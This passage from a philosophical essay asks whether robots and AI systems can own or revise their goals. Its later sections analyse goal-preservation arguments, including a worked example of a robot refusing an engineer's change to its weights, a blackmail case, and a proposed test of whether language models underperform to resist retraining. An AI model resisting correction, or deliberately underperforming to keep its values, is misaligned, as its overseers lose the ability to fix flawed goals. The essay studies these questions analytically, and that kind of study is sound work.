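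The definition may also be easier to satisfy than its supporters intend. Suppose the can collector stores its map of the building in memory that goes blank when the power fails. It needs the map to find the charger, the charger to maintain its power, and the power to keep the map. Each process depends on another, and none would last on its own. With a cheap memory chip, the robot comes close to meeting the definition. Either it now owns its goal of recharging, and ownership is much more ordinary than Jonas believed, or the definition needs to require more. Di Paolo and Iizuka themselves expect that it may need refining to deal with physical self-construction.

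A more basic doubt is whether self-production has anything to do with owning a goal. Boden points out that an artificial hand may come to feel like part of the body although it is not alive. A woman who had one body part after another replaced in this way would have less and less of a body that maintains itself, but it is hard to believe that her wish to see her grandchildren would become less her own with each operation. A supporter could answer that she formed the wish when her body was still alive, but that would make the wish hers because of its history. Self-sustaining habits raise a similar doubt, since a nail-biter's habit keeps itself going even though she may want to be rid of it.

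### Wanting to be moved by a desire

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) summarises the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account as the view that an action is autonomous if the person acts on a desire that they desire to have. The account deals well with a nail-biter who has a first-order desire to bite her nails and a second-order desire not to be moved by it. When she gives in, she does not act autonomously. Frankfurt's account sets no requirement for what a person's body is made of.

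A robot's second-order evaluation would have to assess its priorities rather than its options. The can collector refused the job by 0.16 to 0.15. If its cost function had weighted energy 10% lower, the result would have been 0.144 to 0.15, and the robot would have gone upstairs. A second program could review that weight every night. It might replay the month's decisions and find that the lower weight would have brought in 40 more cans but left the robot stranded twice. If the program counts each stranding as a loss of 100 cans, it will keep the present weight. The robot then recharges because of a priority it has examined and approved.

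The review must also be able to change the priority. A program that always approved the priority's current weight would log its approval but leave the robot otherwise unchanged. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes Gerald Dworkin's definition of autonomy, which requires a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and an ability to identify with them or change them.

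But even a genuine review relies on a standard, in this case 100 cans per stranding, and the designer wrote that too. It is hard to see why the reviewing program should represent the robot any better than the program it reviews. A third program could check the standard, but it would need its own standard, which starts a regress about basic values.

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, gives a reason to think that not just any second level would do. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't enjoy it and doesn't think anything good will come of it. His disposition helps explain why he turns on a particular radio, but it doesn't make the act sensible. The can collector's formula is similar, since it disposes the robot to drive to the charger whenever one number exceeds another. A reviewing program that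 only preserved this disposition would be like a second urge in the radio man to keep the first.

Quinn thought that the radio man lacked a belief that his actions led to something good. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks the man lacked feelings of desire. Mogensen holds that either the belief or the feelings would be enough to make the behaviour intelligible. If Mogensen is right, the can collector would need to judge that recharging was worthwhile, and that judgement would have to affect what it did, but it would not need to feel hungry or dread a flat battery. A language model that produced the sentence "Charging is good" while the old formula controlled the wheels would not meet this condition.

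Mogensen describes an autonomous agent, Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. Artemis can determine her behaviour by rational reflection. Her judgements about what is good or reasonable are fairly accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately. She understands her options, and her values have the right sort of history. Mogensen claims that these conditions are enough for autonomy, but not that all of them are necessary. They don't imply that Artemis feels anything.

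This conflicts with Jonas's view that purposive action requires concern, at least if concern is a feeling. Some philosophers identify emotions with evaluative judgements, which might seem to imply that any agent who can evaluate must have emotions. Mogensen replies that even these philosophers count a judgement as an emotion only if it is about certain things, such as one's own status, and is made in a certain way, for example hastily or dogmatically. Artemis could judge the same matters calmly, and so without emotion.

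The main objection to Frankfurt's account is that other people can instil the approval as well as the desire. Formosa describes the much-discussed case of a 1950s housewife who grew up believing that a woman should be subservient to her husband, and who endorses that belief on reflection. A manufacturer could likewise install a high priority for charging along with a reviewing program that always approves it.

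One reply, based on the work of the philosopher John Christman, is that a value is a person's own if she would not revise it after learning what had influenced it. The can collector might learn that its maker had raised the weight on energy only to save on warranty claims for worn batteries. If the robot would then lower the weight, the old priority was not its own. But a robot that nothing could persuade to change its priorities would pass the test. The test is informative only if the robot can respond to what it learns, and critics of endorsement will ask who gave it that ability and why. Others say an autonomous person must act on the right values, which would exclude the housewife's, but they then have to show which values are right.

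### Where the goal came from

The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that two people can have the same values and still differ in autonomy. In his example, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth has reflected on her life for years and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves working long hours and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. She would pass Frankfurt's test, but in Mele's view only Ann is autonomous.

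Hakli and Mäkelä use this account to argue that robots cannot be morally responsible. They think engineering a robot's capacities is closer to what the dean did to Beth than to the way people normally acquire their character. Others who share their conclusion often point to a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, and roboticists answer that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting, for the sake of argument, that engineers can build every capacity that responsibility requires.

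The argument relies on Mele's concept of compulsion. A value is compelled if the agent's psychological make-up prevents it from voluntarily discarding or greatly weakening the value. If the agent did not arrange the compulsion itself, the value is not authentically its own. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot has at least one such value. A robot needs an objective before it will do anything, even learn, and engineers program that objective, for instance as a reward function that the robot cannot discard. Any action that stems from the objective is therefore not fully the robot's.

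The obvious reply is that people don't choose the genes, parents and accidents that shape their characters either. Hakli and Mäkelä agree, but they say that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. The story is plausible for a human being, and they ask whether we could even imagine it about a robot.

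Their answer is weaker than it first appears, because they also accept Mele's point that compulsion does not require an agent. Natural selection gave people an aversion to pain that none of them arranged and most cannot get rid of, so by Mele's definition it is compelled. Either a woman who pulls her hand off a hot stove is not acting on a desire of her own, or a compelled desire can still be a person's own. The mercenary still differs from present robots because he could give up his father's values, an ability that a robot somebody built might also have.

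Comparing two robots with identical hardware and software makes it easier to isolate the effect of history. One robot has collected cans in the same office for five years. Its battery ran out several times in the east corridor during its first winter, and from this it learned how much weight to give energy. An engineer then programs a new robot with the same code, weights and records. When ordered to clean the fourth floor, both robots refuse.

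On a simple reading of Mele, only the older robot's refusal is its own. Hakli and Mäkelä would say that neither robot's is. They argue that a robot has an objective it didn't choose and cannot shed, whether it learns or follows a complete program, so the five years of experience make no difference.

If we treat the fixed objective as harmless, like the aversion to pain, the difference between the robots is still small. Beth's case is disturbing partly because the dean destroyed values she already had, and the new robot had none. Mele tries to cover such cases by imagining a devil who creates an agent with fixed values, which Mele counts as compelled. The intuition that they are compelled seems weaker here, because nobody has lost anything.

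The robots do differ in whether their reasons are true. The new robot's records wrongly state that it ran flat in the east corridor, where it has never been. If it cites this as its reason for refusing, it is mistaken, whereas the older robot is right. But the new robot could discover the error, measure the corridor itself and conclude that the priority is sound. If it was then able to drop the priority but kept it, by Mele's definition the priority is no longer compelled. A robot's origins therefore seem to matter most when it cannot test and change what it was given.

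### The same refusal in three robots

The can collector could turn down the fourth floor in the same way even if its makers had built it differently. The table compares the robot described at the start with one that can also review and change its priorities, and with an imaginary one that produces and maintains its own body but cannot review or change its priorities. For each, the table shows whether the goal of recharging is the robot's own.

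| What makes the goal its own | Ordinary can collector | Reviews its priorities | Produces its own body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A body to keep stable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-production | No | No | Yes |
| Endorsement | No | Yes | No |
| History | No | No, if it cannot shed the standard behind the review | No, if it cannot shed the goal |

Any reason for saying that the ordinary robot owns its goal would also apply to the phone with the dimmed screen. The case for the reviewing robot is better. Its fixed standard weakens that case, but people may have fixed standards too, and the robot's ability to drop a bad priority meets much of what supporters of the history condition want. The self-producing robot has more at stake than the others because it would cease to exist if it stopped working. But if it could not assess its priorities, it would be in much the same position as a bacterium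 that swims towards sugar.

Whether a robot's goals are its own could also affect what people may do to it. Mogensen argues that interference can wrong someone who meets all his conditions, even if nothing can make her life go better or worse. He compares this with slipping meat into a vegan housemate's stew so that she will be strong enough to look after her sick mother. That would be wrong because it disregards her judgement about how to live, even though her own welfare is not at issue. He leaves open whether the same protection would extend to an agent without consciousness.

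If the manager overrides the robot's refusal and sends it upstairs, she may have to carry it back down. An ordinary can collector makes no such judgement for her to disregard.

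## Could a machine revise its most basic aims?

A program that reviews a robot's priorities every night still judges them by some standard. McFarland thought this was unavoidable, because even an accountable robot could learn values of its own only if it started with others it could not change.

In a *BioScience* review of McFarland's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) thought McFarland had overlooked the possibility that engineers could give a robot the power to undo even its first values and adopt a new highest good. Dennett conceded that this might be unwise, but suggested that it might also be the only way to make a robot that could deserve punishment for its misdeeds and rewards for its heroic acts. One possible reason is Hakli and Mäkelä's view that an act is not fully the robot's if it stems from an objective the robot cannot give up.

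McFarland and Dennett may disagree less than it seems. McFarland is plausibly right that a robot needs some fixed value whenever it learns, but it doesn't follow that the same value must stay fixed all its life. The can collector could use the value it places on safety to adjust how much it values cans this year, then use the value it places on cans to adjust how much it values safety next year.

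For the engineering claim, Dennett cites a 2001 work by the philosopher Peter Suber, almost certainly *Saving Machines From Themselves*, which thanks Dennett for his comments. Suber imagines an intelligent machine that can read, understand and rewrite its own code, with every change taking effect at once. Such a machine could control nearly everything about itself, within the limits of its hardware and of what any computer can calculate. But it would probably have this power long before it knew how to use it. It might soon work out how to enlarge its memory, but learning to make funnier jokes would take trial and error on its own code, which Suber considers about as dangerous as trial and error in brain surgery.

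One danger is what Suber calls "desire surfing". A machine rewrites its code to satisfy one desire, and the change happens to give it another. It rewrites itself again to satisfy the new desire, and acquires a third. Suber sees no reason why this must ever stop, or why the result would be acceptable by the machine's earlier standards. A machine that set out to become less narcissistic might end up wanting to get its way by violence.

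In desire surfing, a machine pursues one aim until another seems better. Its aims could all change this way, but this is a poor example of a machine choosing them. Suber argues that each step may be consensual because the machine prefers the new aim, but he admits that this consent may be invalid if the new aim seems better only because of a botched change to the code.

He is more optimistic about machines that want to be rid of a desire. Unlike an alcoholic, who may know what to do but struggle to do it, a machine would need no effort of will to change its code, though it would struggle to find the right change. Even so, the power to rewrite code helps whichever desire is already stronger, so a machine whose desire to drink was stronger than its desire to quit would not run the cure, even if it were a file ready to run.

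### The regress argument

This suggests a general argument against the idea that a machine could choose all its own aims:

1. To revise a value by choice, an agent needs a standard by which the new value is better.
2. That standard is either another of the agent's values or a mere cause of the change.
3. The agent's first values came from outside, for example from a designer.
4. Therefore, no agent's aims are wholly self-chosen.

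A value can change without a standard. A stray particle might flip a bit in the memory that holds the can collector's energy weight, or the robot might misplace a bracket while editing its code. But the robot wouldn't have chosen the new value in either case. If it rolled dice to pick a new weight, it would have chosen to roll them but not the result. So revising a value does seem to require a standard, as long as revising means changing it for a reason.

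The standard may not have to be either another value or a mere cause. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon contrast Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings better moral insight and better motivation, with Hume, who denied this (Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). If Kant was right, a machine could discover by reasoning that one of its values was mistaken, and the discovery could move it to change. If Hume was right, the discovery would move the machine only if it already wanted to have correct values. The regress argument assumes something close to Hume's view, so it can't be used to refute Kant's.

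Consistency is another possible standard. Suppose the can collector prefers the kitchen to the lobby, the lobby to the stairwell and the stairwell to the kitchen. It could drive in circles until its battery ran out, so almost any goal would give it a reason to fix these preferences. But consistency alone doesn't determine which of the three it should drop.

A robot's first values come from outside it, but so do a person's, since people don't choose their genes or their parents. If this prevents robots from directing themselves, it prevents people too. No agent could choose its first values, because it would have to judge them before it valued anything. A lack of wholly self-chosen aims therefore cannot be what separates robots from people. Self-direction, the ability to set or revise one's own ends, does not require wholly self-chosen aims.

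*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* rejects the demand for a deeper standard. It argues that autonomous actions come from an agent's substantive commitments, through a motive of care that connects its momentary desires to its values, and that no procedure of rational reflection makes an agent autonomous. If so, adding another program to review the can collector's weights would not help. The robot would need to care about something, and Jonas and Mogensen disagree about whether a machine can.

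### Changing every value, one at a time

An agent might also replace all its values gradually. Suppose the can collector values staying charged, clearing cans and keeping people away from its wheels. In its first year, it finds that chasing distant cans drains its battery and takes it through crowds. Because this conflicts with its other two values, it replaces clearing cans with keeping corridors passable. In its second year, it finds that long stays at the charger leave corridors blocked and force people to step around it, so it replaces staying charged with being available when someone needs it. In its third year, it finds that stopping whenever anyone comes near makes it useless to the people who call it, so it replaces keeping people away from its wheels with letting them decide how close to come.

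After three years, the robot has none of its original values, though two values were in place at each step. The robot didn't need a permanent value to have reasons for each change.

One could reply that the rule "judge each value by the other two" never changed. Alan Turing made a similar point about learning machines in 1950. He thought that learning changes only minor rules, while the rules that completely describe the machine's operation stay the same. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States. Suber uses the same comparison but thinks the changes can go deeper. He argued in a book on constitutional law that a system can amend its own most basic rules without paradox. A country that needs a two-thirds vote to change its constitution could use such a vote to require three quarters in future. In the same way, the can collector could use its reviewing rule to adopt a different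 one.

The way the processor executes instructions would still be fixed. But that is not one of the robot's aims, because the same processor would run a program with the opposite values.

Gradual revision answers McFarland's claim that some values have to be immutable, but the robot's later values still depend on the ones it started with. If its designer had given it three different values, it would have judged its first year differently and might have ended up with other values, and the same is true of a child with different parents.

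### Why a robot might refuse to change

A robot that could revise its basic aims might have a good reason not to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, would protect their utility functions from modification unless someone explicitly counteracted this tendency. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. A sensible agent would still change its instrumental goals whenever it learned of a better way to achieve its final ones.

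Suppose a robot scores plans on work done and safety, and counts each safety point twice. Plan P would earn 4 points for work and 5 for safety, and Plan Q would earn 7 for work and 3 for safety. An engineer then offers to reverse the weights.

| Weights | Score for P | Score for Q | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1, safety 2 (present) | 4 + 10 = 14 | 7 + 6 = 13 | P |
| Task 2, safety 1 (reversed) | 8 + 5 = 13 | 14 + 3 = 17 | Q |

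The robot has to judge the engineer's offer by the weights it has now. By those weights, a future in which it carries out Q is worth 13, compared with 14 if it keeps its weights, so it would lose a point by accepting. If it expects to face the same choice 100 times, it would lose 100 points. It therefore refuses, even though it would score 17 after the change.

Some changes to the robot's weights would not affect which plan it chooses. The two plans tie when safety counts one and a half times as much as the task, so reducing the safety weight from 2 to 1.6 would still leave P ahead. The robot has no reason to resist that change unless it expects to face closer decisions, where the lower weight could change its choice.

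The argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. A robot that started with the reversed weights would refuse to adopt the others, because adopting them would lead it to carry out P, which it scores at 13, instead of Q, which it scores at 17. A designer who got the weights wrong at the start might therefore find them hard to correct.

### Where the refusal breaks down

A robot can resist in this way only if it represents its own weights, foresees what a change would do and cares about the results. The can collector, with its product rule, does none of these things, so it would let an engineer rewrite the rule. A planning robot whose goals ended at midnight would also have no reason to protect its weights from changes that took effect the next day.

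In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis points out that many AI systems don't maximise anything, and contrasts maximising paper clips with making enough of them. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state that the system either reaches or does not. A robot that has made enough paper clips, and has no need to guard them, loses nothing if someone then gives it a new goal.

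Dennis also argues that no machine can have a perfect model of the world, so even a robot that would never knowingly change its weights might do so by mistake. A maximising robot might even take that risk knowingly. Suppose a software update would add a point to the task score of both plans but has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the weights. If the weights stay the same, the robot carries out P, now worth 15 by its present weights. If they flip, it carries out Q, now worth 14. The update is therefore worth 14.9 on average, against 14 without it. The robot should install it, because it values keeping its present weights only to the extent that losing them would lead to worse outcomes.

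Uncertainty about its weights can even give a robot reason to accept a change to them. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent chance to its present weights being right and a 30 per cent chance to the reversed ones. On average, P is worth 13.7 and Q 14.2, so it would choose Q. But if its owner could tell it which weights were right, it could choose P or Q accordingly, for an average of 14.9. The robot should therefore give up to 0.7 points to find out, even though the answer might overturn its present weights. This calculation assumes that a point under one set of weights is worth the same as a point under the other, which is the exchange-rate problem again.

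A defender of goal preservation can say that this robot does have a fixed goal, which is to act on the right weights. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar argument in Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A biologist had asked him why a highly intelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips could not see that preserving ecosystems was worthier. Häggström replies that if the machine did switch for that reason, its goal had never been simply to make paper clips, but to make them until it found something worthier. This is consistent, but if every change of mind proves that the final goal was something else, the claim that rational agents keep their final goals becomes true by definition, and we can no longer use it to predict which machines will change what they do.

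Both Häggström and Bostrom accept that a machine might give up a final goal in a bargain. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paper clip machine and destroy every paper clip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. Obeying leads to more paper clips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this reasoning holds under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under a newer one, functional decision theory. Some supporters value that theory because it would make agents immune to such blackmail.

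Bostrom also lists gentler cases. A machine might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. It might want to become an agent motivated by compassion. Or it might delete part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to justify. The wish to become compassionate comes closest to self-direction because the machine itself wants the new goal for its own sake, whereas in the ultimatum somebody else picks the goal.

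Each round of reinforcement learning may change a robot's weights without requiring the robot's agreement. The argument for goal preservation applies only to actions the robot can choose, so it predicts resistance only if the robot knows about the training and can affect it.

### Judging whether a goal is worth having

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine could have "full autonomy", which is roughly what self-direction means here. He doesn't claim that anyone could build such a machine today. He thinks the argument for goal preservation, which he calls the finality argument, is mistaken because it treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world.

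Totschnig first argues that what a goal means to a machine depends on what else it believes. A machine that has turned all the paper in the world into wire objects, leaving nothing for them to clip, has to decide whether they are still paper clips. More precise wording would not remove the difficulty, because technical terms also depend on theories. A metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and a second. If an eighteenth-century chemist had left us instructions to remove all the phlogiston from a room, we would have to decide whether to give up or work out what he would have wanted had he known about oxygen. Totschnig concludes that a machine that learns and reinterprets its goal in this way is, for practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal will be.

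This is a good reason to doubt that we can predict what a learning machine will do with its instructions, but a machine that reinterprets them may do something its designer never imagined while still trying to follow them. The robot that filled a bowl with wax apples because it couldn't tell them from fruit had not changed its aim.

Totschnig's second argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore not pursue just any goal it had been given. He considers four accounts of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will) and argues that on each we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source. He concludes that we need not fear a machine that turns everything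 into paper clips, but also that we can't expect to keep a highly intelligent machine under control.

The weak point is the step from understanding to motivation. A machine could know that people expect goals to have reasons behind them, and predict accurately which goals they would call pointless, while its own software still ranked actions by how many paper clips they would produce. Bostrom allows for such a machine even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. It might predict and plan very well but lack whatever ability it needs to grasp those facts. He compares it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We may call the man irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

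Dennis questions the claim that a machine with a fixed final goal would lack full autonomy. She imagines a layered system whose top goal is to serve humanity. When it judges that there are enough paper clips, it chooses something else to maximise. Its top goal never changes, yet Dennis thinks many people would call it fully autonomous. Its designers could also build in the values it uses to choose among its goals, so full autonomy might be compatible with keeping it friendly. By the definition of self-direction, the machine sets some of its own ends but cannot revise the one the others depend on. That is much more than the can collector can do, though Totschnig would say it is not enough for full autonomy.

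Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future machines on present ones, which understand only a narrow field. Segerdahl (2022), an ethicist who discussed the article on a blog, sees a similar habit in Totschnig. He thinks people in this debate assume they should project some human self-image onto future AI, and argue only about which one. Totschnig objects to the image of today's machines because he prefers that of our own general intelligence. Segerdahl asks whether it is meaningful to look for the right image at all. His doubt applies to both camps, since neither the person who changes her life after much thought nor the self-driving car with a fixed destination is a reliable guide to machines that don't exist yet.

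### Does intelligence include reflecting on goals?

Müller and Cannon reach a conclusion similar to Totschnig's by asking what intelligence is. They criticize an argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity because it would be beyond human control and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They think these two premises rely on different ideas of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it. But only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal, can be combined with any goal. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, and a machine that reflected on its goals might revise them.

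Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such a program suppose it might realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. To think about bribes and power switches, it has to reason about things outside the game. If it can do that, it seems arbitrary to say it would stop short of questioning its goal.

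Häggström answers that the program could certainly consider whether some things matter more than winning, but would not necessarily conclude that they do. To an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so nothing is better than winning. Greater intelligence would make the agent less likely to believe otherwise, just as it would make it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. He concedes that this reading of "better" would be too narrow if there are objective moral truths, and he leaves that question partly unsettled.

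Some of Müller and Cannon's own examples fit Häggström's view. They describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, and a general who withdraws from a battle to win the war. The adult presumably wanted a pleasant afternoon more than a victory, and the general still wants to win the war. Both drop an instrumental goal for the sake of another goal they already have, as the can collector does when it leaves a can behind to go and charge.

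Their better evidence is that people sometimes seem to give up final goals. Someone raised to think that counting grains of sand was the point of life could come to see it as a waste of time. Häggström takes such flexibility as a sign that people don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try one after another until something suits them. Totschnig accepts that this explains some cases, but he thinks people also change goals because their view of where value comes from has changed.

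The two sides could both be right about different machines. Bostrom's thesis is that almost any goal could in principle be combined with high intelligence, which leaves open how many intelligent machines would keep their goals. An engineer could build one machine that ranks everything by a single explicit function, and another that weighs many partial aims against one another and sometimes gives some up. Häggström himself says that a superintelligent machine's design may affect how often it reflects on its final goals. If so, knowing that a machine can reflect isn't enough to tell whether it will revise its aims, because we also need to know what its reflection can change.

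### Do language models have aims to protect?

Nobody writes down weights for a large language model's priorities, so researchers have to infer those priorities from its choices. A model with a stable preference between two outcomes should choose the same one when only the wording changes. Masumori and Ikegami's "game" sentence is a small test of this, because it left the rules and energy levels unchanged.

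Only two of the eight models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacked less often with the sentence than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without it, which looks more like indecision than a preference. The other five never attacked.

Even GPT-4o's change is weak evidence. If each condition had only six trials, as seems likely, a difference that large would turn up about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. With eight models in the study, it could easily be chance. The consistent models are also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which obeyed every treasure order too, may have a settled preference for obeying, or training may have taught them to follow orders and avoid violence without giving them any view about what the outcomes are worth. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might behave differently.

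To test whether a model protects its aims, researchers would have to measure how it trades one outcome against another across many different wordings, tell it that further training will reverse one of those preferences, and give it a way to prevent this by doing its task less well. Even perfectly consistent choices would not be enough to show that it protects its aims. The robot that weighed P against Q would accept a limited loss to keep its weights. If a model's preference changes with the wording, it has no single set of weights from which to work out how large a loss to accept.
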